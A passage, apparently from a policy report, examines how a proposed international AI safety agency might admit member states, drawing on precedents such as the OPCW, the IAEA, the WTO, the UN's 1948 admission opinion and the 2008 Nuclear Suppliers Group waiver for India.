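The EU pays far more. It set aside about €14 billion for the Western Balkans and Turkey for 2021–27, and later added a fund of €6 billion in grants and loans for the Western Balkans. Montenegro's share of the newer fund is about €380 million, or roughly €600 per inhabitant. The EU releases the money in instalments as governments complete agreed reforms. In 2022 the European Court of Auditors examined earlier spending of about €700 million on the rule of law in the region. It found that the money helped with technical reforms but did little about political interference in the courts, largely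 because governments lacked the will.

Legal drafting help costs much less. In the year to July 2025, the OPCW reviewed draft or existing laws from six countries, brought together 23 African members that lacked complete laws, and invited a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, to its headquarters. Only two more countries, the Philippines and Samoa, completed their chemical-weapons laws that year, though some of the drafts may become law later. The IAEA publishes model provisions for nuclear laws and reviews members' drafts on request.

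Nigeria is an example of what outside help can achieve when a government wants to improve. Its aviation audit score rose from about 70 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 per cent in 2026, according to Omobola in the newspaper *Vanguard*. Nigeria had traced the causes of its failures and written a plan for each. A regional safety body also lent it experts before and during ICAO's return visit, Okeke-Korieocha reports. But Nigeria has a large aviation industry that depends on its reputation, so it may have needed the help less than other states do.

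### Laws that exist only on paper

A candidate that wants to satisfy a reviewer quickly will be tempted to copy another country's statute. Development economists call it isomorphic mimicry when an institution takes on the outward form of a successful one but cannot do its work. The Republic of Congo's diamond rules are an example. A government may do this in good faith, because its ministers can expect money and staff to follow once the law exists.

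Asking for more law does not solve this problem. ICAO reports that this summer it trained more than 110 auditors to distinguish "the formal existence of processes" from their actual use. The training used case studies on what counts as reliable evidence and when to ask further questions.

An AI agency could test the regulator as well as holding interviews. The agency's staff might choose a data centre from the electricity company's customer list, then ask the regulator to obtain its chip records and visit it within ten days. A regulator with a good law but no budget, or no legal right to enter the site, would probably fail. The agency could repeat the test at a different site after the state joins. A government could prepare for the test and neglect the regulator afterwards, but the agency would still learn more from it than from a translated copy of the law.

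### A small state with no large data centre

Most countries would not need the full statute. If a country has no large chip cluster, its law mainly has to keep it from becoming a hiding place. The law should require notice of large chip imports and new data centres, prohibit any training the treaty bans, including training by the country's citizens abroad, and let inspectors visit suspected sites.

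The OPCW already grades duties in this way. Its seven measures apply to everyone, and countries with declarable chemical plants have additional ones. For AI, the grades might look like this:

| | No large data centre | Large data centres | A frontier developer as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Two or three officials | Inspectors who can check chips and sites | Specialists who can also test models |
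| Reports | A yearly declaration and notice of large chip imports | A register of chips and large customers | Planned training runs and safety-test results as well |
| Powers | Entry to suspected sites, and fines | Power to cut off a customer | Power to stop a training run or a release |
| Law in force | Before the first large chip delivery | Before entry | Before entry |

The first column's deadline would let a small country join at once and pass its law later, once it had something to regulate. Suppliers would hold back the chips until the agency had confirmed that the law was in force. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no similar step after entry that denies a member something it wants if it has no law.

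Countries in the third column can afford a regulator, but their parliaments may refuse to create one. In the United States, the Senate would normally have to approve the treaty by a two-thirds majority, and both houses would have to pass the statute. If the agency required the law before entry, it could wait years for the member it most needed. If it admitted the United States on a promise to pass the law, Congress might later change what was promised, as it did with chemical inspections.

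A model law would save small countries some drafting time, but they would still have to adapt it to their own laws. The OPCW reports that some countries cannot include all of the convention's definitions because they have put the ban in a general penal code. An AI agency could offer a short version for countries in the first column and send a lawyer to fit it to local rules on fines and searches.

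Small countries could also share inspectors. Six Eastern Caribbean states have a common aviation authority, so each doesn't have to hire its own specialists. But the authority's failures affect every member, and all six were in Category 2 in April 2025, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025). ICAO has begun to assess such regional bodies, but so far only when they volunteer and pay. An AI agency that let members delegate inspections should examine the shared office before relying on it.

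The cost for the first column would be small. Suppose that each country employs three officials at $50,000 a year and spends another $50,000 on travel, computers and legal advice. For 100 countries, the total would be

100 × (3 × $50,000 + $50,000) = $20 million a year.

In 2025 this would have bought about 640 H100 chips. Testing frontier models is much more expensive. Britain gave £100 million in initial funding to the body that became its AI Security Institute. Most small countries could not match that and would have no reason to.

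Most existing AI schemes have wider aims than regulation. In February 2026 Guterres called for a global fund with a target of $3 billion to give developing countries skills, data and computing power. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, helps governments assess how ready they are for AI, and Singapore and Rwanda have written a playbook for small states. The new World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai promotes cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). These programmes could teach officials about AI, but an agency would still have to pay for people who can inspect a data centre.

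If candidates paid, as they do at the OECD, poor countries would have another reason to stay out. Voluntary funding would leave the work dependent on one or two donors, who might favour candidates they wanted to influence. The agency could instead charge chip suppliers. A levy of 0.02 per cent on $100 billion of sales would raise the $20 million, and the companies that sold the most chips would pay the most towards tracking them.

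## Should a state's political system and human-rights record count?

Founders of an AI agency would have to decide whether a government's use of AI to track its critics should affect its admission, even if it has a well-staffed AI regulator and declares every chip. A *political criterion* concerns how a state governs itself and treats its people, such as the EU's requirement of democracy and the rule of law. A *technical criterion* concerns only the state's AI, including its chips, laboratories, regulator and safety tests. The AI bodies that governments have already set up differ on whether political criteria should count.

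### The existing AI bodies

Fourteen countries and the EU launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 to promote responsible AI, and it joined forces with the OECD in July 2024. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* sets out three conditions that a new member must meet and continue to meet. It must adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI and show that it actively promotes responsible AI, "grounded in human rights", at home and abroad. It must also be able to nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute. Existing members receive the candidate's application form exactly as submitted and decide by consensus.

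The human-rights condition concerns a country's work on AI, not its elections, and members have not applied it strictly. Of the partnership's 46 member countries, 38 belong to the OECD. The other eight are Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy without national elections, was not among the 44 countries in the partnership when the merger took place, so the democracies that were already members must have agreed to admit it. China and Russia are not members.

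The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its members, the EU and the outside states that helped draft the convention may sign it (Council of Europe, 2024, Article 30). A Council of Europe guide (2025) lists eleven such outside states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay.

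Any other state needs an invitation under Article 31. Its foreign minister normally requests one in writing, and the Committee of Ministers, in which every Council member has a seat, decides. Approval requires two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all the members, so at least 24 must vote in favour. Every state already party to the convention must also consent. Article 31 lists no criteria. The preamble refers to cooperating with states that "share the same values", and the parties decide which states those are.

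For now the Committee cannot invite anyone, because the convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council members. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 20 states and the EU as signatories, most recently Albania in June 2026. Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. The signatories from outside the Council are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

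The convention opposes the use of AI for unlawful surveillance and censorship, and each party must have an independent body to oversee compliance. But it does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. An AI safety agency would want to inspect work in these exempt areas, such as a large training run inside a laboratory or a model built for the army. A state could therefore satisfy the convention without accepting any check on its frontier development.

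The Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed, appears to ask much less of newcomers. After 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman counted 38 founding members and invited more states to join, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

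Chinese officials present this openness as a principle. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) says that China welcomed "all parties" before the signing, and China Daily reports an official's statement that China rejects "closed and exclusive development models". The agreement does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether later candidates will face a vote or a test. The July signatures suggest that joining was easy at first, since several states sent their ambassadors to sign two weeks after the ceremony.

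The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders, and few of these would pass a test of democracy. But the organisation has little reason to be selective. Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). A repressive member could do little damage to that work, which doesn't require anyone to trust the member's declarations.

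Several governments have joined bodies on both sides. Brazil and Serbia belong to both the Global Partnership and the Shanghai organisation. Senegal, the partnership's only African member, may also belong to both, since ten African countries signed the Shanghai agreement in July. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention on the day it opened for signature and the Shanghai agreement less than two years later. Indonesia is a founding member of the Shanghai organisation and a candidate for OECD membership. These states do not seem to feel they must choose, though they have not had to give anything up to join either side.

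### Why politics might matter

An agency that supplied its members with chips, models or training could help a government repress its people. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a mobile app that police used in Xinjiang, in western China. The system behind the app flagged people for investigation if they used too much electricity or stopped using a smartphone. If the agency helped build a similar system, the other members would share the blame, and voters in democracies might turn against the agency.

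A state's political system also affects how far others can believe its declarations. An undeclared data centre is harder to hide in a country with a free press, independent courts and an opposition. In a police state, an engineer who reported one would risk prison, and the engineer's family might too. Inspectors should therefore be less reassured when nobody in such a country reports a violation.

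Past cases fit this argument only partly. The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme. But democracies have hidden things too. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched a small amount of uranium in 2000 without declaring it. It disclosed this after its Additional Protocol took effect and required it to report more of its research. South Africa's white-minority government gave inspectors unusually good access to its nuclear records while most of its people still could not vote. A country's politics may help an agency decide how closely to inspect it, but they are a poor substitute for inspection.

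Supporters of political criteria also argue that members with common values can agree more quickly and share secrets more safely. This is probably true of a body that writes principles about privacy or discrimination, where a one-party state and a democracy want different things. Members of a safety agency need to agree on less. The United States and the Soviet Union each considered the other's political system illegitimate, but they negotiated limits on nuclear missiles for decades because neither wanted a nuclear war.

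### Why technical criteria might be enough

A dangerous AI system could harm people far from the country that built it. Thieves could copy its weights to another country in hours, and a cyberattack or engineered disease that began in a state with a bad human-rights record could spread to other states. The agency's members therefore have an interest in how safely such a state runs its laboratories, whatever they think of its government.

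A strict political test would also exclude the countries that outsiders know least about. China, the second-largest AI power, is the obvious example. An agency that excluded it for its treatment of dissidents would have no right to enter Chinese data centres.

Suppose that a repressive government has a 20 per cent chance of attempting a banned training run in a given year. If it is a member, inspectors and foreign intelligence together would catch 60 per cent of attempts. If it is outside, intelligence alone would catch 20 per cent. The chance of an undetected run would be

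0.2 × 0.4 = 8 per cent inside, and 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent outside.

Excluding the state would be safer only if membership more than doubled the chance of an attempt. Membership might do that if the state received many more chips when it joined, but inspection alone would hardly do so. The numbers are invented, and membership would look worse if the government found a way to deceive inspectors. Still, the danger in admitting such a state comes mainly from what the agency gives it, such as chips.

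Critics also expect members to apply political criteria unevenly, and the Global Partnership's membership is some evidence for this. Pegasus, a spyware tool from the Israeli company NSO Group, lets an operator read nearly everything on a target's phone. Journalists and researchers have linked the governments of Hungary, India, Mexico, Poland and Saudi Arabia to its use against reporters, activists or opposition figures. All five countries belong to the partnership, as does Israel, whose defence ministry licenses Pegasus exports. A government outside the partnership could reasonably ask why its own surveillance should count against it.

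An agency could make its test more consistent by relying on an outside index of political freedom. But a member's government can change quickly while its data centres stay in place. If the agency expelled a member after a coup, it would lose its right to inspect those data centres just as less accountable rulers took power.

### How security treaties treat repressive governments

Treaties on the most dangerous weapons generally admit any government that accepts their duties. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have included Iraq under Saddam Hussein, Libya under Gaddafi and North Korea under Kim Il Sung. All three broke its rules, but without the treaty the IAEA would have had much weaker grounds for demanding access to their nuclear sites.

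Syria is a harder case, because it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after the sarin attack near Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy during the civil war, but it did not declare everything. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017, and members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Still, a human-rights condition would have kept Syria out in 2013 and probably left the whole stockpile in Assad's hands.

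The IAEA's rules include a minor political criterion. Members must consider whether a candidate state is able and willing to act in accordance with the UN Charter, whose purposes include respect for human rights. The agency has still admitted monarchies, military governments and communist states.

The International Atomic Energy Agency penalised South Africa for apartheid. Its Board of Governors gave South Africa's seat to Egypt in 1977, and two years later its General Conference rejected the South African delegation's credentials. South Africa remained a member but went on building nuclear weapons through the 1980s. Wider sanctions probably did more to weaken apartheid than the loss of a Board seat, and governments can impose sanctions without giving up inspections.

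These treaties are an imperfect guide for AI. A chemical weapon has almost no peaceful use, so admitting Syria did not oblige anyone to help it make chemicals for policing. An AI agency would deal in chips and models, which a ministry could use for both hospitals and censorship. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar difficulty because it provides for helping members with peaceful nuclear energy, and supplier countries have responded by adding their own conditions to sales.

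### Separating safety from technology

An agency could split its functions in the same way. Every state could join the safety side, where members would declare their computing power, accept inspections and warn each other about incidents. Members would share technology under separate, stricter terms, which could include a human-rights test.

Export law already includes human-rights tests. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires an exporting state to assess whether a buyer could use the weapons for serious violations of human rights, and to refuse the sale if the risk is overriding. China joined the treaty in 2020, although it would be unlikely to accept a general review of its own political system. Since 2021, EU rules have required a licence to export surveillance technology that is not on the EU's control list if the authorities warn the exporter that the buyer may use it for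 repression. Both sets of rules apply to individual sales, so a government could be refused a phone-tracking system but still be allowed to buy a computer for weather forecasting.

Restricting AI chips in general would be a clumsy way to protect human rights, because surveillance needs so few of them. Take a country of 100 million people who each send 50 messages of 20 words a day, or 10^11 words in total. A small language model with 10 billion weights performs roughly 2 × 10^10 operations for each word it reads. One H100 manages about 3.5 × 10^19 useful operations a day, so reading every message would take around

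(10^11 × 2 × 10^10) ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 57 chips.

A government could buy that many from a smuggler. The software, access to phone networks and the engineers who connect them are harder to replace, so a human-rights test would achieve more if it also covered them.

Splitting the functions would weaken the agency's bargain with repressive states, because a government that received no chips would have less reason to admit inspectors. Members could reduce this problem by selling chips to any state that let the agency monitor their use in declared data centres, and applying the human-rights test only to surveillance products, model weights and subsidised research. Some governments could still use the chips for repression. Inspectors could verify that nobody was running a banned training job, but many governments would refuse to admit them if they also had to report which ministries used a data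 centre and why.

The agency could also separate membership from participation in its decisions. Under Article 23 of the Council of Europe's convention, the parties may restrict a state's role in their meetings if the Council has expelled it for serious human-rights violations. The state remains a party and keeps its duties under the convention. An AI agency could similarly keep a government off a committee that discusses weaknesses in other countries' models while continuing to inspect that government's data centres.

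Supplier states would still apply the technology test unevenly, as the sales of Pegasus suggest, and commercial interests would influence their decisions. But if they misjudged a buyer, the agency would keep its right to inspect.

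## Can existing members keep out a state that meets the conditions?

Existing members can usually keep out a qualified state if the organisation's rules let them vote on admission. The law may forbid them from adding conditions, but a court can do little about a government's private reasons for voting no. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, faced this limit in 1948, when the General Assembly asked it about the rules for joining the UN.

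### The 1948 opinion

The Soviet Union said it would vote for Italy and Finland to join the UN only if Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania could join too. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a member could make its vote depend on such a demand. In *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948), the Court ruled by nine votes to six that a member could not.

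Article 4 of the UN Charter opens membership to an applicant that is a state, is peace-loving, accepts the Charter's obligations, is able to carry them out, and is willing to do so. The majority of the International Court of Justice treated these five conditions as a complete list. It reasoned that if members could add others, they would have almost unlimited discretion and the list would serve little purpose. It considered a demand that other countries join at the same time to be a new condition, unrelated to the applicant's own merits.

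The opinion still left members considerable discretion. They could consider any fact they could reasonably and in good faith connect with one of the five conditions, and the condition that a state be "peace-loving" might cover most of its foreign policy. The judges also addressed only the conditions that a member openly states, and accepted that the reasons in a member's mind are "subject to no control".

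Four of the six dissenters, Jules Basdevant, Bohdan Winiarski, Arnold McNair and John Read, wrote a joint opinion that treated the five conditions as a minimum. The Charter gives the decision to two political bodies, the Security Council and the General Assembly, and the four judges expected such bodies to weigh political consequences, as long as they acted in good faith. They also found it strange that a member could vote for a reason it was not allowed to mention in debate. The majority's reading fits the Charter's wording better, but the dissenters' reading was closer to what members did next.

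The opinion was only advisory, and any permanent member of the Security Council could still veto a candidate. The Soviet Union kept vetoing countries friendly to the West, while the United States and its allies denied Soviet-backed candidates the seven votes they needed in the 11-member Council. The Assembly then asked the International Court of Justice, in *Competence of the General Assembly for the Admission of New Members* (1949), whether it could admit a state without the Council's recommendation. The Court ruled in March 1950 that it could not. After Indonesia joined that September, the UN admitted no new members for more than five years.

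Relations between the blocs eased after Stalin's death in 1953, and Canada led an effort to admit 18 waiting countries together. Nationalist China, which then held China's seat, vetoed Mongolia, and the Soviet Union vetoed Japan in return. The Assembly admitted the other 16, including Italy, Spain, Hungary and Albania, on 14 December 1955. The Council had voted on each country separately, as the Court required, but the result was the kind of package deal the Court had ruled out.

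### Vetoes for other purposes

Greece objected for decades to the name of its northern neighbour, Macedonia, because a Greek region has the same name. In 1995 Greece promised not to keep its neighbour out of international organisations if the country applied under a provisional name, but in 2008 it stopped NATO from inviting the country to join. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that Greece had broken its promise, but NATO still did not invite the country until it had agreed to change its name to North Macedonia.

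North Macedonia joined NATO in March 2020, and that November Bulgaria blocked its EU talks in a dispute over language and history. The talks formally began in 2022 under a compromise, but North Macedonia must add Bulgarians to the peoples named in its constitution before they can go further. The party that won its 2024 election wanted guarantees that Bulgaria would make no more demands. The country had already changed its name to satisfy another neighbour, so its politicians had reason to doubt that this concession would be the last.

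Hungary's veto against Ukraine is harder to judge. Viktor Orbán's government had blocked the opening of negotiating clusters. His successor, Péter Magyar, approved opening the first in June 2026, after Ukraine promised changes to the language, education and political rights of its Hungarian minority, according to Xinhua's *Hungary greenlights Ukraine's EU accession negotiations after minority rights progress* (2026). Hungary could connect its demand for these changes with a published condition, because the Copenhagen criteria include the protection of minorities.

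Hungary's conduct in the autumn is harder to defend on that ground. It let two more clusters open on 13 October (Euronews' *EU advances Ukraine accession as Hungary lifts veto* (2026)) but blocked the last two (Zoria's *Ukraine's last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut* (2026)). The Ukrainian magazine Focus (2026) says Hungary gave the other 26 members no explanation. In early November, Ukraine's ambassador to the EU said Hungary had no new substantive objections (Euronews' *Hungary is not blocking Ukraine's EU accession talks, Kyiv's ambassador insists* (2026)). Hungary withdrew this veto on 20 November.

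Any of the EU's 27 governments can block a candidate state at many points in the accession process. Members must decide unanimously to open each of the six negotiating clusters and to close each of the 33 chapters, which requires at least 39 decisions.

Georgia used its veto over Russia's entry to the WTO to press Russia over Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions that Russia recognised as independent after the war of 2008. Georgia wanted some control over the goods that crossed their borders with Russia. In November 2011 Switzerland brokered an agreement under which a neutral company would monitor trade along three corridors, two of them through the disputed regions. The monitors would work outside those regions, so neither government had to concede who ruled them. Georgia gave up its veto before the monitoring began. Russia joined the WTO in August 2012, but the two governments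 did not sign contracts with the company, SGS, until 2017 and 2018.

China has opposed India's application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016. India can already buy nuclear fuel for civilian use under a 2008 waiver, but full members decide the group's rules and admit new members by consensus. China argues that India should first join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and membership of that treaty or an equivalent is one of the factors the group considers. China is also India's rival and a close partner of Pakistan, which applied at about the same time. If India got in first, it could veto Pakistan. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each reason matters.

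A member can also obstruct a candidate without voting against it. Iran applied to the WTO in 1996, and for nine years the United States prevented members from setting up a working party. *Joining the Club* (Davis and Wilf 2017) reports that American officials repeatedly told members the United States was still reviewing Iran's trade policies. The United States relented in 2005 to encourage Iran in nuclear talks. Between 2011 and 2015 the working party did little because members could not agree on a chairperson.

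### How well political ties predict membership

These cases are well known because the disputes were bitter, so they don't establish how often politics affects admission. Davis and Wilf tested for political influence on admission to the GATT and later the WTO, using data from 1948 to 2014. They measured how long 144 countries took to apply after becoming eligible, and how long 80 countries spent negotiating, 62 of which had joined by the end of the period. Their measures of political alignment were democracy, alliances with members, and how closely a country's UN votes matched those of the United States, on a scale from −100 to 100. They controlled for each economy's size, wealth and openness to trade, and for the share of its trade that was with members.

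Among countries in negotiations, each extra point of voting similarity multiplied the rate of joining by about 1.011. Bulgaria's average score was about −44 in the early 1980s, and Bolivia's was about −6 between 1948 and 1987. For two candidates that far apart, the one closer to the United States would join at about

1.011^38 ≈ 1.5

times the rate of the other. Democracies also negotiated somewhat faster, though the evidence for this was weaker. Alliances, openness to trade and trade with members had no statistically significant effect on the length of negotiations.

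Politics also affected who applied. The same 38-point difference made a country about 23 percentage points more likely to have applied in its first year of eligibility. Even former colonies that could join without negotiating applied sooner if they were politically closer to the members, so fear of a veto cannot be the whole explanation.

In *The forces of attraction*, Davis and Pratt (2020) extended the analysis to 231 economic organisations between 1949 and 2014. They excluded organisations that any state could join, and pairings of regional organisations with countries outside the region. This left 570,695 observations, each recording whether a given country belonged to a given organisation in a given year. The country was a member in about 37 per cent of them.

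In estimates that held trade with members constant, a country's probability of membership rose by about 6 percentage points when the share of members that were its allies rose from 15 to 42 per cent, an increase of one standard deviation. An alliance with the member that had the largest economy raised the probability by 12 points. In an estimate of how much weight states gave to politics and to trade, politics accounted for about 44 per cent of the membership decisions.

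The effect of alliances was smaller in organisations that require a supermajority, unanimity or a committee's approval to admit a member. This is surprising if politics affects admission mainly through vetoes. Perhaps strict procedures make it harder to bring in an unqualified ally, but organisations that choose such procedures may also differ in other ways. The effect was more than twice as large in security organisations as in economic ones. An AI agency that inspected data centres with military uses would probably resemble a security organisation in this respect.

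Davis (2023), in *Discriminatory Clubs*, uses membership rules from more than 300 organisations to argue that states treat these organisations like social clubs, favouring friends and excluding rivals. Stone (2023), reviewing the book, notes that outside the WTO the data seldom distinguish countries that never applied from those that members turned away. Countries on bad terms with the United States may also not apply because they expect rejection. He adds that the apparent effect of alliances may partly reflect shared values or ideology. The research supports the claim that political ties influence membership, but it cannot show how many qualified states members have kept out.

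### Which voting rule an AI agency might choose

If the United States and China both belonged to an AI agency, each would want to admit friendly states and exclude rivals. The voting rule would determine how much power either had to do so alone.

| Rule | Example | Main risk | What the United States or China could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open accession | Non-Proliferation Treaty | States join without intending to comply | Neither could block a candidate |
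| Simple majority | IAEA | Members admit a state that a large minority distrusts | Either could lose the vote and withdraw cooperation |
| Two-thirds majority | WTO, on paper | A bloc of just over a third refuses | Either could block with enough allies |
| Consensus | Nuclear Suppliers Group | One member's unrelated dispute stops a candidate | Either could block alone |
| Technical certification | Trager and colleagues' proposal | Governments fight over the experts | Either could try to control appointments or funding |

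Open accession would let inspectors into the most countries, because neither power could exclude the other's allies. However, Stone describes Davis's argument that easy entry can make an organisation too large and varied to agree on anything, after which some members form smaller clubs. An AI agency could limit this by leaving later decisions on technical standards to a smaller elected council.

Under a **simple majority** rule, neither power could block a candidate alone, but an outvoted power could retaliate. In 2011 UNESCO's members admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14. The United States, which had provided about 22 per cent of the budget, stopped paying. In an AI agency it could also withhold chips or intelligence about hidden data centres, both of which the agency would find harder to replace than money.

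If admission required a two-thirds majority, a large minority could block a candidate but a single government could not. In an agency with 60 members, blocking would take 21 votes, so the United States or China would need 20 others on its side. But the rule works only if members vote, and the WTO's members wait for consensus even though its rules allow admission by a two-thirds majority. An AI agency could avoid this by requiring a vote within, say, six months of the final inspection report.

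**Consensus**, which the Global Partnership on AI uses, would make both powers more willing to join because neither could lose a vote on a new member. It would also expose candidates to every member's grievances. Suppose that each of 60 members had a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a given candidate for its own reasons. The chance that nobody objected would be only

0.98^60 ≈ 30 per cent.

The United States and China might then approve each other's candidates, as the blocs did in 1955, and admit states whose declarations the inspectors had not accepted.

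**Certification by a technical body** would let inspectors decide whether a candidate had declared its chips and given its regulator enough power. As a safeguard for members, the certified state could join automatically unless they all voted to refuse it. The WTO uses a similar rule for rulings in trade disputes, which take effect unless every member rejects them. The United States was still able to block new appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. An AI agency would need a way to fill expert posts when members could not agree.

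Whatever the rule, the agency could require an objecting member to name the unmet condition and give evidence to the inspectors. A determined government could still invent a pretext, as the American answers on Iran suggest, but the inspectors could check it. A deadline in the treaty would make it harder for members to stall by vaguely claiming that they were still studying the application.

### Admission without full relations

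Under Article XIII of the WTO Agreement, an existing member can refuse to apply the agreement to a newcomer without blocking its entry, and the newcomer can likewise refuse to apply it to an existing member. The existing member must give notice before members approve the newcomer's terms of entry, so it cannot use the clause later to avoid an inconvenient duty. The newcomer has normal WTO relations with all other members.

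Japan entered the GATT in 1955 under an earlier version of this *non-application clause*. Fourteen members, including Britain and France, refused to extend GATT treatment to Japan because they feared its cheap exports. Most of them relented over the following decade. The United States used the current version when Russia joined the WTO in 2012, because an American law still made normal trade relations conditional on emigration rights. Congress changed the law that December, and the two countries then applied the agreement to each other.

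The clause helps a member that does not want obligations to a newcomer. It would not have satisfied Georgia, which wanted Russia to accept customs monitoring and would have gained nothing by refusing WTO relations. A member that wants a concession from the newcomer will still prefer to use a veto if it has one.

An AI agency could use such a clause for benefits that members give one another, such as chip sales, computing time or details of a model's weaknesses. The United States could then accept a Chinese ally as a member without sharing technology with it, and China could do the same with an American ally. The clause should not cover declarations, inspections or limits on training. Otherwise the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, could both join but refuse to apply the agreement to each other.

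## When are important holdouts let in on easier terms?

Members of a regime sometimes relax a rule for a state that refuses to accept it, because they would rather have that state partly inside than wholly outside. The best-known case is India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) lifted its ban on most nuclear trade with India. This exception was country-specific, meaning that it applies only to India, whereas a criteria-based one would be open to any state that met published tests.

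### The bargain with the United States

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied. India had promised Canada and the United States that it would use their supplies only for peaceful purposes, and the explosion broke those promises, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. Exporting countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in response. Its 1992 rule on safeguards shut India out of most nuclear trade. The five recognised nuclear powers were exempt, but India had tested too late to count as one of them.

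In July 2005, the *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (Bush and Singh, 2005) announced an exchange. Bush would ask Congress to change American law and ask allies to change the international rules. The Congressional Research Service (2006) noted that this was at odds with nearly three decades of American policy. In return, Singh made several promises, many of which were already Indian policy. India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards and sign an Additional Protocol. It would also continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, tighten its export controls and not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it.

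India set out its separation plan in March 2006 in *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (Ministry of External Affairs, 2006). It offered to put 14 of the 22 power reactors it was running or building under safeguards. But four of the 14 were already under safeguards, and Russia was building two more under a deal that required them. The plan therefore added only eight reactors of 220 megawatts each. Together they came to 1,760 megawatts, less than two large American reactors produce. India also agreed to close CIRUS in 2010.

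India kept the other eight reactors and its weapons plants closed to inspectors. It also excluded its two fast breeders, reactors that can produce more plutonium than they use. India alone would decide which future reactors were civilian, and it could exclude a plant that did only civilian work if it stood inside a larger strategic complex. The Arms Control Association reported that Singh told parliament that nothing in the deal limited the weapons programme, while American officials insisted that they were not recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state.

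On 1 August 2008, the IAEA approved a safeguards agreement written for India, which took effect in May 2009 (IAEA, *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2009). It covers the plants India lists. India's Additional Protocol, in force since 2014, requires India to provide information but gives inspectors no wider right of access, according to Hiroshima Prefecture (2026).

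### The waiver of September 2008

The NSG decides by consensus, so every member had to accept the exception. According to the Carnegie Endowment, members proposed more than 50 amendments to the American draft in August, and few survived. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led calls to end trade if India tested again and to ban certain sensitive sales. India demanded an exemption without such conditions. *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India* reported that Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, made at least two dozen calls in two days to win over the remaining objectors. India's foreign minister repeated the pledge not to test on 5 September, and the group adopted the waiver the next day.

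The waiver for India (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2008) lets members sell nuclear goods for use in the country's safeguarded civilian plants. Members must tell one another about certain approved transfers and meet if any of them thinks events call for it. The waiver has no end date and does not say that trade stops after a nuclear test. New Zealand declared that a test would make the waiver void, but the group would need consensus to cut off trade. One supplier with contracts to protect can therefore keep the exemption in place, just as one objector could keep the ban in place before 2008.

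American law is stricter and ends nuclear trade after a test unless the president intervenes. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Howard Berman, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that an NSG waiver without similar terms would put American companies at a "severe competitive disadvantage". Congress approved the deal anyway, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate.

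India later joined three other export-control groups. It entered the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016 without giving up its missiles, then joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods, in 2018. It remains outside the NSG, where China objects to its membership, and was still gathering promises of support in June 2026, when Slovakia offered its backing (India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms*).

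### Arguments over the exception

Rice called the waiver a "very big step forward for the nonproliferation framework". India had been cut off for 34 years and built weapons anyway, so suppliers had little reason to expect that more isolation would make it disarm. With the waiver, inspectors would enter more plants, and India would have fuel contracts that it could lose if it tested again or sold dangerous technology.

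Opponents objected that India had been rewarded for staying out of the NPT. South Africa had dismantled its bombs and accepted inspection of all its nuclear material, and India now got much the same access to nuclear trade while keeping its bombs. The WILPF, a women's peace organisation, said the waiver broke the NPT's rules.

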